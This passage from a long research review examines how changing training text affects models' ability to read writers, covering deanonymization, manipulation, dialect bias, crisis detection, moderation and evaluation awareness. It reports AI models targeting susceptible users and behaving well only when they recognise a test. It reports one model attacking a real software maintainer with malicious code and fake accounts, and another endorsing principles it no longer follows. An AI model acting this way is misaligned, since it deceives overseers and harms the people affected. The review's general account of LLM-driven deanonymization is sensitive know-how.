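Here π₀(y) is the probability of answer y before this training, r(y) is how much people like the answer, and β sets how close the model must stay to its starting point. If the model began by answering exactly as people do, any difference in r between answers makes it answer less like them. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this using only human-written answers and human votes. The more weight popular answers received in training, the less probability the trained models assigned to new human answers. Favouring unpopular answers also lowered that probability, so the unequal weighting itself was the cause.

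Raters also tend to like typical text. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined 6,874 pairs of equally correct answers and found that people rated an answer as more helpful if a base model found it more probable. If r includes such a bonus, α log π₀(y), then among equally good answers

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β)

If the base model gives one answer 80% of the time and the only alternative 20% of the time, an exponent of 3 raises the first answer's share to 98%.

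Post-trained models can often still produce the rarer answers. When Zhang and colleagues asked them for several answers together with their probabilities, the models recovered 66.8% of the base model's variety in creative writing. A model that kept answering California or Texas when repeatedly asked to name a US state came close to how often each state appears in a large web corpus when asked for a distribution. The models recovered this variety without retraining, so it had only been hidden, but the remaining third could be either hidden or gone.

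Post-training also makes models slightly worse at predicting what people do. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, used transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants. Base models predicted the participants' responses better than their post-trained versions did in almost every comparison. The difference averaged only 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions. However, it grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Further training on human responses improved predictions even on new tasks.

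Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) found a more mixed pattern in *SimBench*, where models predicted how a group's answers would be distributed. Post-trained models did better than base models on questions where people mostly agreed, but worse where people were most divided. Large post-trained models scored best overall, partly because they follow instructions better. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers read base models' predictions from answer probabilities but asked post-trained models to state percentages. Extra reasoning, which helps models name authors, made almost no difference.

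### Models that play the user

Developers often test assistants on simulated users, usually by telling another assistant to play the user. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) showed in *Flipping the Dialogue* that this works poorly. They trained Llama 3 base models on 343,951 real ChatGPT conversations to predict the user's messages instead of the assistant's. An AI-text detector rated real users' opening messages 90% human on average, compared with 80% for UserLM-8b, the larger of their models, and 3% for GPT-4o playing a user. GPT-4o also almost never ended a conversation when the real user had. As the assistant, GPT-4o solved 74.6% of coding and maths tasks with itself playing the user, but 57.4% with UserLM-8b.

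Training from a base model gave better results than training from a post-trained one. But before this training, the base models were worse than the post-trained models at predicting users' messages, perhaps because they hadn't been adapted to the chat format. A base model may therefore retain more information about how people write, but a researcher who tested it without further training could conclude the opposite.

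A later comparison was much less favourable to UserLM-8b. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks, then compared 31 simulators with them. On a scale from 0 to 100, people scored 92.7 for similarity to one another. The best simulator scored 76.0 for similarity to people, and UserLM-8b scored 62.0, below eleven of the twelve general-purpose models in the main results. UserLM-8b is small, and its training conversations weren't about changing flights, so this doesn't refute the earlier finding, but it does mean that starting from a base model isn't enough to produce a realistic user. The simulators were generally too cooperative and too alike, and rarely showed realistic frustration.

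These experiments measure how well models answer as people would, and a model can do this badly but still be good at inferring facts about people from their writing. There is less evidence on this second ability, but it also includes cases where the ability was hidden. Llama 3.1 8B identified native languages about twice as well through token probabilities as through direct answers, and Fable named far more Reddit users outside its coding tool than inside it. A researcher who suspects incidental unlearning should therefore compare the old and new base models first. This isn't always possible, even for open models. Binz and colleagues note that the largest recent Qwen models have no public base versions.

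### Why a loss could go unnoticed

Developers mostly look for side effects with standard benchmarks, which don't test how well a model infers things about writers from their text. O'Brien and colleagues tested their filtered models on academic knowledge, everyday physical tasks, likely continuations of a scene and the last word of a passage. A model could pass all of these tests even if it had lost its grasp of dialect. The researchers warn that removing so much text may have effects that standard benchmarks miss.

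Adding a few suitable questions to a large benchmark wouldn't be enough if developers looked only at the average. The GPT-2 model that Renduchintala and Bhatia started with averaged 74.8% across 67 grammatical patterns but scored only 20.9% on sentences like "Only tenants who Jodie knows ever complain". Even Llama 3 70B, which averaged 84.2%, scored at chance on sentences like "It's herself that Helen blames".

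Some losses would look like improvements. If a model replies that it can't tell who wrote an anonymous post, its developer may count this as good behaviour. A privacy test that counts such replies would give the same score to a model that can't identify the writer and to one that would identify them if asked differently.

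## Harms that rely on reading the writer

A stalker, a fraudster or a prejudiced employer can misuse a model that reads people well. If a data change weakens that ability, it might therefore prevent some harm, even if the developer only wanted better maths scores. The argument has three premises:

- The harm needs the ability, so a model couldn't cause it by other means, such as using facts that people state.
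- The data change really removes the ability.
- No other route replaces it, such as a web search, an older model or a little extra training.

Suppose that 30% of cases of some harm need the ability, that a data change blocks half of those, and that offenders find another way in 60% of the blocked cases. The harm then falls by

0.3 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.06

or 6%. These figures are invented, but because the terms multiply, one weak premise is enough to make the benefit small. A model that reads people badly may also cause new harm by misunderstanding them, which would offset some of the gain.

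### Privacy

A model can sometimes name the author of a single unsigned text, partly from its style. But someone trying to unmask an anonymous account often has many posts, which provide facts as well as style to work from.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, measured how often language models can identify people from such material. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, and had a model remove names, links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent then searched the web for each person, at $1 to $4 per profile. It correctly identified 226 (67%) and named the wrong person for 25. It also seemed to identify 9 of 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews about their research, though Lermen and colleagues had to judge those matches by hand.

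In a larger test, the researchers tried to find the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. Models summarised what each person had revealed, narrowed down the candidates and compared the most promising ones. When the system was set to answer only if confident, so that 99% of its answers were right, it found 45.1% of the people. An older method that compares attributes such as cities and programming languages found 0.1%.

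Style can't explain much of that result. The LinkedIn summaries covered facts such as jobs and schools, and contained little personal wording to compare with someone's forum comments. In another test, the researchers represented Reddit users only by their opinions of films and tried to link each person's activity in different film forums. At 90% precision (nine in ten answers were right), they linked 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned at least ten. Models could extract writing style as a feature in some of the experiments, and no main test removed style alone. The claim that a model blind to style would still threaten anonymity is therefore an inference, but the LinkedIn result supports it well.

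People who publicly link their accounts are probably easier to find than people who are trying to hide. An attacker may also be looking for someone who isn't among the candidates at all. Let π be the share of targets who have a matching account, t the share of those whom the attacker links correctly, and m the share whom the attacker links to the wrong account. Let f be the share of targets without a match whom the attacker links to somebody anyway. Then

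precision = πt / (πt + πm + (1 − π)f)

Suppose t is 50%, m is 2% and f is 1%. If every target has a match, 96% of the attacker's answers are right. If only one target in a hundred has a match, two out of three answers identify the wrong person. An attacker can make fewer mistakes by answering less often. Lermen and colleagues estimate that their method would link at least 9% of matchable Reddit users at 90% precision, even if only one target in 10,000 had a match.

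The formula also shows how losing an ability could increase harm. A model can use style to check a match that the facts suggest. If it lost this check but answered as readily as before, f would be higher, and its user would blame more people for posts they didn't write.

Changing the training data is most likely to protect people who write short texts that reveal few facts about them, such as an anonymous peer review or a whistleblower's memo. In the paraphrasing tests, models relied heavily on wording to identify private reviewers. The protection would be incomplete, because anyone can keep using open models that have already been released. An employer with a dozen suspects and samples of their emails could also use conventional stylometry.

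### Manipulation

A persuader can use personal information about someone to choose an argument. Salvi and colleagues (2025) studied persuasion by a model that had such information. If a company or campaign already holds it, the model doesn't need to infer it from the person's phrasing. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that personalisation affected persuasion less than other factors did. If so, even a model that could learn nothing about its audience would keep most of its persuasive power.

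Reading the user matters more when a model chooses whom to manipulate. Williams and colleagues trained models on user feedback, and the models learned to target susceptible users. A simple calculation shows why the ability to pick them out could be essential. Let v be the share of users who are susceptible, d the share of those whom the model detects, and f the share of other users whom it mistakes for susceptible. Suppose that manipulation earns one point of feedback from a susceptible user and loses one point with anybody else. Manipulating the users it picks out then pays if

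v · d > (1 − v) · f

If 2% of users are susceptible and the model detects 80% of them with a false-alarm rate of 1%, it gains an average of 0.016 points per user from manipulation and loses 0.0098 to false alarms, so training rewards manipulation. If it detects only 40% of them with a false-alarm rate of 5%, it gains 0.008 and loses 0.049, so training discourages manipulation. In this example, a moderate drop in the model's ability to detect susceptible users would remove the incentive.

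This is a good argument that losing the ability to read the writer would have benefits, but it depends on susceptible users being rare. If 60% of users were susceptible, a model that couldn't tell which ones were would do best by manipulating everyone. People also reveal their susceptibility in what they say, so a user who writes "you're the only one I can talk to" is easy to identify even after the message is rewritten in a neutral style.

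The ability could also come back if a developer removed personal writing from pretraining but then trained the model on millions of conversations. Those conversations supply real messages to learn from, and training on user feedback rewards the model for learning who responds well to flattery or pressure. How quickly this would happen is unknown, but models can learn a lot from small amounts of relevant text.

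### Unequal treatment

Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that models gave worse answers to users who seemed less educated or less fluent in English. Models from 2025 also still show covert prejudice against African American English. A model that couldn't recognise a writer's dialect, schooling or native language presumably couldn't discriminate on those grounds.

A model can fail to single out dialect for two different reasons. It may interpret "The boiler be cutting out" the same way as "The boiler keeps cutting out", and give tenants who write either sentence the same advice. Or it may have been trained on so little of the dialect that it treats the first sentence as a mistake. Filtering and rewriting the training text would tend to produce the second kind of model. That model may still have been trained on plenty of standard English that associates such grammar with a lack of education,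 so it could misinterpret the sentence and still be prejudiced against the writer.

To see how the two problems combine, suppose a model misreads 5% of messages in a dialect and, out of prejudice, gives worse answers to 10% of those it reads correctly. The share of messages that get a worse answer is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.145

or 14.5%. Now suppose a data change halves the prejudice but triples the misreading. The share rises to 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.05, or about 19%. With a smaller increase in misreading, speakers would be better off, so the answer depends on measurements that nobody seems to have made on matched models.

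The indirect evidence is mixed. Educational filtering made a model much worse at predicting tweets in African American English, but the Phi-3 models, trained on textbook-like text, were not unusually weak on dialect questions on average. Hofmann and colleagues found stronger prejudice in larger models, which could come from the models' better grasp of the dialect or from what other people write about its speakers.

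Some ways of making models fairer rely on understanding dialect. An employer could have one model restate every applicant's answers in neutral English and a second model judge only the restatements. The second model would have much less dialect to react to, but the first would have to know that "be cutting out" describes a recurring fault. If the first model misread the phrase, the applicant would lose marks for something they never said.

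To measure both effects, researchers could ask a matched pair of models to restate messages from dialect speakers, and have speakers of the dialect check the meaning. They could then compare the quality of each model's advice on only the messages it understood. A smaller gap in advice would count as fairer treatment, and more failed restatements would show that it came with poorer understanding of the dialect.

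### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. It is harmless in itself, but a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass every test developers use to decide whether it is safe to release. *Truesight* argues that the advanced form of this ability depends on reading the writer, because a model has to infer "who is asking, in what context, and why". The post includes no measurements of this.

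Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, made the first systematic ones. They gave models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test. The score, called AUROC, is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents using tools. People reached about 0.92, according to Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*

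*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 12 models and 746 new transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones. Because the transcripts differ, these scores aren't directly comparable with those in the earlier study. Both studies asked models outright, which shows what they can recognise but not how often they think about it during a task.

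The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) examined both in October 2026, after a serious incident in July. During a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, though AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. In the follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often they tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise.

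Mythos 5 tried in 60% of runs and the newer Opus 5.5 in none. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test (a test of its conduct) in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified such a test 45% of the time. Later Anthropic models were much more aware of being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether they have become better behaved or just better at noticing tests.

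Anthropic's own figures also show that models' awareness of being tested is rising. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes them from the company's report on Mythos 5.2. A review of the model's internal activity linked this awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little idea of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

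### When a model mistakes reality for a test

Suspecting that a scenario is artificial can make a model more or less likely to act harmfully. In the AISI simulations, models that suspected a test of their conduct generally held back. But a model that thinks its targets are imaginary may be more willing to attack them. GPT-6 Astra's output described its tool results as made up in 89% of runs, and the model still tried to deliver malicious code in 32%.

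In the July incident, Mythos 5 described a real maintainer as simulated. A model worse at telling tests from reality might make this mistake more often, so losing that ability could cause harm as well as prevent it.

Better recognition alone wouldn't have stopped Mythos 5, though. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the incident in a simulation, adding as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was real. After about four, the model usually acknowledged, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. Even after the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. They suspect "motivated reasoning", because every clearly invalid justification they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would allow the attack to continue. A change to the training text that affected only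 how well the model reads people would not fix this problem.

### Style, layout and implausible content

A data change could make tests harder to recognise only if models recognise them by the style of the prompt. The evidence points more to layout and content, at least in small models. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, sorted the reasons that six small models gave for calling something a test. They used four categories from Needham and colleagues:

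- formatting, such as multiple-choice options or stiff, formal questions
- artificial details, such as mock websites
- memories of a known benchmark
- reasoning about the purpose of the request

For models with fewer than five billion parameters, over 90% of the stated reasons concerned formatting and artificial details. For models with around 12 billion, about 60% did, and about 35% concerned memory and reasoning about purpose. The stated reasons may not be what determined the models' answers. If they are roughly accurate, the models rely to some extent on stiff phrasing, but also on many cues unrelated to who wrote the prompt.

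Devbunova tested the effects of tone and layout separately. She trained a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary user messages, then had another model rewrite the user messages. The probe classified 94.5% of them as tests when they were rewritten in a benchmark layout, such as a question with four options. It classified almost none of them as tests when the rewrite only made the tone formal. This is strong evidence about that probe, but it covers one fairly small model and doesn't show how a larger model would interpret the same messages.

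Some of a model's ability to tell tests from real use seems to begin in pretraining, where a change to the data could affect it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that probes could already separate tests from real use in the base versions of two Olmo 3 models, and that post-training strengthened the distinction. But the tests were benchmark questions and the real examples were chat messages, so the base models may have been distinguishing layouts.

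More capable models probably use the manner of a conversation. Li and colleagues asked models several questions about each transcript and selected the most useful questions for each model. For four of six models, these included whether the interaction seems natural, for example through "spontaneous phrasing, informal tone, or reactive follow-ups". This is the best sign that a user's style matters, though the question also covers how the conversation develops.

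The assistant's style also affects how realistic a conversation seems to a model. All the models judged conversations with replies by Claude Opus 4.5 to be the most like real use. When each model instead wrote its own reply to the same opening messages, the original source of the conversation explained 63% less of the variation in scores. The assistants' replies had therefore contributed more to the differences than the users' requests had.

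Some content reveals a test whatever style it is written in. One business task in the same study included the sentence "We will also grade your final message." Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated it as decisive evidence of a test, while GPT-5.4 reasoned that real work could also involve grading. Changing the training text would not hide such a sentence, but a test designer could delete it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) reports a realistic set-up that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use. Better test design can therefore prevent reliable recognition without making a model worse at understanding its users.

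A change to the training data would also have to reduce evaluation awareness by more than improvements in the models increase it. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that this ability rises steadily with model size.

### Tests written by machines

Models now write many of the tests. AISI used an automated pipeline to produce its 100 scenarios, and Opus 5 ran the simulations. Even a model trained on little human writing might therefore recognise machine-written tests well. This is an inference, because none of these studies compared models trained on human text with models trained on synthetic text.

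If s is a machine-like style, Bayes' rule gives the odds that a prompt is a test:

P(test | s) / P(real | s) = [P(test) / P(real)] × [P(s | test) / P(s | real)]

Suppose 90% of test prompts have this style and only 5% of real requests do. A model that notices the style can then multiply its odds that the prompt is a test by 18. A model trained mostly on synthetic text would have plenty of practice noticing the style, and current models can already tell several companies' systems apart by their writing. The model would still need to learn that the style is more common in tests, perhaps from published descriptions of how developers build tests.

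The clue is weaker if real requests are also machine-written. If half of them had the same style, noticing it would multiply the odds by only 1.8. More real requests may already be machine-written, as software agents send more requests to other models. Li and colleagues dropped one of the earlier study's questions because it assumed that real requests always come from people.

A lack of human text could also cause the opposite mistake. A model that had rarely seen messages like Jodie's might take her double exclamation marks and missing apostrophes for a generator's attempt to sound human. It would then be more likely to treat a real tenant as part of a test.

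### Where a data change might help

Of the four harms, the loss of privacy is the one a data change would most plausibly reduce, mainly for ordinary people whose short, unsigned texts reveal few facts. Someone with a long posting history would benefit much less, because an agent can search that history for facts.

It might also reduce targeted manipulation, if susceptible users are rare and later training on user feedback doesn't restore the ability to find them. Ordinary persuasion would probably change little. The case that it would reduce unequal treatment is weaker, because dialect speakers could face less prejudice but more misunderstanding, and end up worse off. Evaluation awareness is the least likely of these harms to fall in large models, which can detect a test from its layout, its content or the style of the machine that wrote it.

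## Protections that rely on reading the writer

A model that reads people well can also protect them. Suppose Jodie, while asking a chatbot about boiler pressure, writes "dunno why i bother, theyd all be better off without me x". She hasn't said she is thinking of suicide, so a safeguard can help her only if the model infers that she might be. The safeguard fails if a change to the training data weakens that inference and nothing else, such as a human moderator, supplies the missing fact.

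The failures would probably be uneven. A model trained mostly on textbooks and rewritten web pages should still understand people who write like textbooks, but would be most likely to misread people whose writing least resembles its training text. An average could hide this. Suppose a detector catches 90% of crisis messages in standard English and 70% of those in a dialect that accounts for one message in twenty, or 89% overall. If a data change lowers the dialect figure to 40%, the overall figure falls by only 1.5 points, but the detector misses 60% of the dialect messages instead of 30%.

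### Recognising distress

OpenAI estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also estimates that about 0.05% of messages, or 500 in every million, contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Per million messages, a detector that caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would raise 450 correct alarms and nearly 10,000 false ones. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would still leave about 1,000 false alarms. To reach that lower rate, the detector has to distinguish "this boiler will be the death of me", which is almost certainly a joke, from Jodie's message, which probably isn't.

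Chatbots have become better at handling explicit statements. After an update in October 2025, GPT-5 met OpenAI's guidelines in 91% of more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. These are OpenAI's own automated scores, and they measure the whole response, not just whether the model recognised the user's distress. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users in a mental health crisis. *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (Axios, 2026) reports that leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly, but most were too willing to help with farewell notes and suicide-related fiction, even when the user's distress should have been apparent.

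Models are worse at detecting suicide risk when the signs are indirect. The company mpathic tested six models using 300 role plays about suicide designed by 50 clinicians, and Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that the models had trouble with subtler signs. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review, concludes from simulations that chatbots often miss risk when the language is indirect or the signs are spread over several messages, both of which are typical of teenagers. How accurately chatbots identify suicidal teenagers in real conversations is unknown.

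Some of these failures have little to do with how well the model reads the writer. *Between Help and Harm* found that models gave neutral or even instructional answers to indirect crisis messages that they could label as crises. In *Risk and Refusal* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B gave inattentive replies to 49% of Reddit posts about suicidal thoughts. Adding a classification of the risk raised that to 67%, while adding guidance on how to respond lowered it to 0.7%. But all of these posts came from a collection about suicidal thoughts, and in ordinary use a system would first have to identify the few conversations where such guidance applies.

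Chatbots can also miss children's hints about abuse. Egal and Taskin (2026), in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, describe a girl who asks for help with volcano homework and mentions that her arm hurts because her mother's boyfriend gets angry when she makes mistakes. They wrote five test conversations based on how children disclose harm and tried each on six consumer chatbots. None of the 30 responses included the kind of open, non-leading question that specialists in interviewing children recommend. All six chatbots recognised abuse when a child reported that it was happening to a named friend, but they did much worse when a child mentioned their own situation in passing.

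A neutral rewrite of the homework message would keep the injury and the boyfriend's anger, so a model could learn to recognise this kind of disclosure without seeing a child's spelling or phrasing. The model would still need examples of people mentioning serious things in passing, and a rewriter told to remove digressions would delete those mentions.

Evidence on slang and dialect is thinner. *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* used text that teenagers typed on their phones. In a small trial without labelled examples, GPT-4o mini didn't reliably separate suicidal language from general distress, so the researchers added eight examples to the prompt. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) tested models on calls in Levantine Arabic. Some models labelled nearly every call as at risk, but translating the calls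 into English could preserve performance. Translation removes most dialect wording, so much of the evidence of risk must have been in the callers' meaning, although the translator still had to understand the dialect.

Studies of depression disagree about which groups are worst served. Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024), in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, tested older statistical models on Americans' Facebook posts. A model trained on White people's posts had a correlation of 0.39 with depression in other White people and 0.13 in Black people, according to the figures that Wang (2024) reproduces in *Large language models for depression prediction*. When the model was trained on Black people's posts instead, the correlation for Black people was still 0.13. More text from a group is therefore not always enough to improve predictions for that group. De Freitas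 (2024), in *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, suggests that people may hide distress in public posts, which would leave little for any model to find.

*Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (2025) later found the opposite ranking. A language model given one example had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on depressed and non-depressed people) of 0.84 for African American, 0.69 for Hispanic and 0.66 for White participants. Neither study isolates dialect, since many Black Americans write in standard English.

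### Recognising children

A chatbot has to identify which users are children to give them extra protection, and some children lie about their age. OpenAI therefore introduced a separate model that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*, the model uses the account's age, the times of day when the user is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT* reports that ChatGPT blocks sexual roleplay, graphic violence and depictions of self-harm, among other things, for accounts flagged as a minor's. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds that the estimate can change, so an account with the adult version may later lose it.

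Most of these signals don't require reading the writer. Someone who is active only after school hours looks young however they write, so a model that could no longer recognize how teenagers write could still support this kind of system. Reading the writer matters more for a new account or a service without accounts, where there are few other signals, but even Claude Fable 5 usually misjudged the age of a 17-year-old who wrote formally.

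OpenAI doesn't appear to have published error rates. Because most users are adults, even a low rate of wrongly flagging them could produce many mistakes. If 10% of accounts belonged to minors, and the system flagged 90% of those and 5% of adults' accounts, one flagged account in three would belong to an adult. If the system relied on style, it would tend to flag adults who write as casually as Jodie and miss teenagers who write formally.

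The privacy objection is that a company has to profile all its users to find the children. Adults whom the system flags by mistake can take a selfie to prove their age, but this means giving up more personal information. Looking for signs of abuse is even more intrusive because it means inspecting what children say. Egal and Taskin point out that this conflicts with laws protecting children's data. They also warn that a sensitive detector could refer thousands of ordinary families to child-protection services, because children often say things like "my dad yelled at me".

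### Recognising malice and abuse

Abusive people often avoid abusive words. A landlord might write to a tenant, "Saw your little one at nursery on Tuesday, bless her. Be a shame if you had to move." A moderation model that has learned how people make veiled threats would flag this message. A neutral rewrite might lose the threat by saying only that the landlord saw the tenant's child and hopes the family will stay.

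The opposite mistake is to treat friendly language as abuse. Some communities have reclaimed slurs and use them among themselves with affection or pride, so whether a use is hostile depends on who is writing. Suppose half of all uses of a word come from inside the community, and that 5% of those are hostile, compared with 90% of uses from outside. Overall, 47.5% of uses are hostile. If a moderator can't tell which group a writer belongs to, removing every use would delete more harmless posts than hostile ones, while removing none would leave all of the abuse.

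*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four general models, four moderation systems and Perspective API, an older moderation tool, on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post. Agreement between the systems and the community majority ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was lowest for the slur that Black communities have reclaimed, on which nearly every system scored below zero. One moderation system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

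The comparison is somewhat unfair to the systems. The annotators were told to assume that the writer belonged to the community, but the models' task definition doesn't include that assumption. WildGuard was also built to check requests to chatbots rather than social media posts, and the general models, such as GPT-4o, are old. Still, moderation systems have to judge real posts without being told who wrote them.

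Better instructions helped some of the systems, but not always by making them better at telling reclaimed uses from hostile ones. When Chance and Chang instructed ShieldGemma that reclaimed language was allowed, its F1 for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but it also became more likely to miss hostile uses.

Dialect causes similar errors. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), a study of commercial moderation services, has a category for harmless comments that a service mistook for hate speech because they were in a dialect such as African American English. Young people's language causes errors too. In *Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!* (2025), GPT-4o caught only 26% of what young people considered offensive and 3% of what they considered harassment.

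None of these studies compared models trained on different text, so they can't show that filtering or rewriting caused the errors. But models trained on less toxic text were earlier found to be worse at recognising toxicity, so removing more informal writing could plausibly lead to more errors. Reading the writer better also has a drawback, because a moderator that allows a slur only from members of a community has to guess users' race or sexuality.

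### Understanding what people want

A broader version of the argument concerns AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. An assistant that serves many people needs to know how their values differ. Helen may want a firm date in writing, while Jodie may mainly want to know that she isn't being a nuisance. If one model rewrites both complaints as "tenants want prompt repairs", a model trained on the result learns only what the two tenants have in common. Their values may also show more in what they complain about, joke about or apologise for than in anything they state outright.

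*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), the source of the posts about slurs, keeps every annotator's answer because attitudes to reclaimed language vary within a community. A training text that records only the majority view would hide this disagreement. But a faithful summary of each person's view could preserve it without their spelling or phrasing, so the disagreement is a stronger reason to include many people's testimony than to keep their exact words.

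Work on alignment pretraining seems to suggest the opposite, because it used synthetic text to improve a model's conduct. The premise is that a model learns how AI systems are expected to behave partly from training text about them, including stories about AI that turns on people. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each. They then asked the models 4,174 questions in which an AI assistant chooses between a good action and a tempting bad one, such as secretly making its successor loyal to itself. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before post-training.

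| Training text | Questions with matching synthetic documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary web text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The benefit remained after post-training. When the prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. Versions of the method lowered average scores on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

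The synthetic documents supplemented the web text without replacing any of it, and they made up only about 1% of the training tokens. The result therefore doesn't show whether a model could learn human values without human writing. The questions also test whether an AI avoids deception and power-seeking, not whether it knows if Helen wants a date or an apology, so a model could do well on them and still misunderstand what its user is asking for.

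It is also unclear how far the improvement in conduct extends. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested some of the same documents on a model similar to o4-mini, which was then trained in reasoning but not in safety. Documents about good AI still led to better answers on the multiple-choice questions than documents about bad AI, but the difference was smaller. In more realistic chats, the two kinds of document mostly had similar effects, and when the model acted as an agent, neither made a significant difference on average.

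Results with documents about specific principles are mixed too. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that such documents could lead two models with identical later training to adopt different values. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained a model on 190 million tokens about a fair-trade charter, then on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. After the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit, it followed the charter 13% of the time.

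### Keeping the ability but limiting its use

Developers could try to keep the benefits of a model's ability to read people while preventing the harms. They would leave varied human writing in the pretraining text, then restrict how the finished model uses what it has learned.

Restrictions are easiest to add through post-training, which could teach a model to respond to signs of distress but decline to name anonymous authors. However, the model keeps the underlying ability, which can resurface. Claude Fable 5.2 named Reddit users far more readily in one interface than in another, and in O'Brien and colleagues' tests, further training quickly undid deliberate suppression.

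Asking a model about its principles may not reveal such a change. In the charter experiment, Baines and colleagues found that the model recited and endorsed the charter about as readily after the 164 examples as without them, even though it now mostly chose profit. A model might likewise say it never identifies anonymous writers, then identify them when a task rewards it.

Access rules can help when a company runs the model on its own computers. The company can limit bulk requests, ban people who use the model to unmask others, and allow the model to interpret only messages the user wrote. That last rule is hard to enforce, because a stalker can paste in a stranger's post and claim to have written it. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can't enforce any of these rules.

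Separate classifiers offer a stronger division. A classifier that can output only "possible crisis" or "no crisis" is much harder to misuse than an assistant that answers any question about a writer. Anthropic told Axios that it already uses classifiers to recognise signs of crisis and offer support. A separate classifier can also be better at its task. *YouthSafe* (2025) describes a classifier trained partly on real chats with young people. On self-harm, grooming and mental health risks, it reached an F1 of 0.66, compared with 0.18 for a general safety classifier, though it still missed 41% of cases.

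A developer could train only the classifiers on lightly filtered human writing and train the assistant on cleaned and rewritten text. The assistant would then be less able to read writers, so there would be less of that ability to misuse. But a classifier's warning is only useful if the system responds well to it. Egal and Taskin note that the classifiers they examined exist to block, filter or refuse, which is the wrong response to a child who has just disclosed abuse. Telling a parent could be worse if the parent is the abuser. The results of *Risk and Refusal* suggest that a warning should come with guidance on what to do. The assistant would still have to apply that guidance to a person it reads poorly.

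The developer would also have to know in advance which judgments need a classifier. Egal and Taskin examined 17 sets of safety categories, including several designed for children. Of the 144 categories defined clearly enough to classify, none covered a user revealing that somebody else was hurting them. A developer who built classifiers from those lists would leave this case to the assistant.
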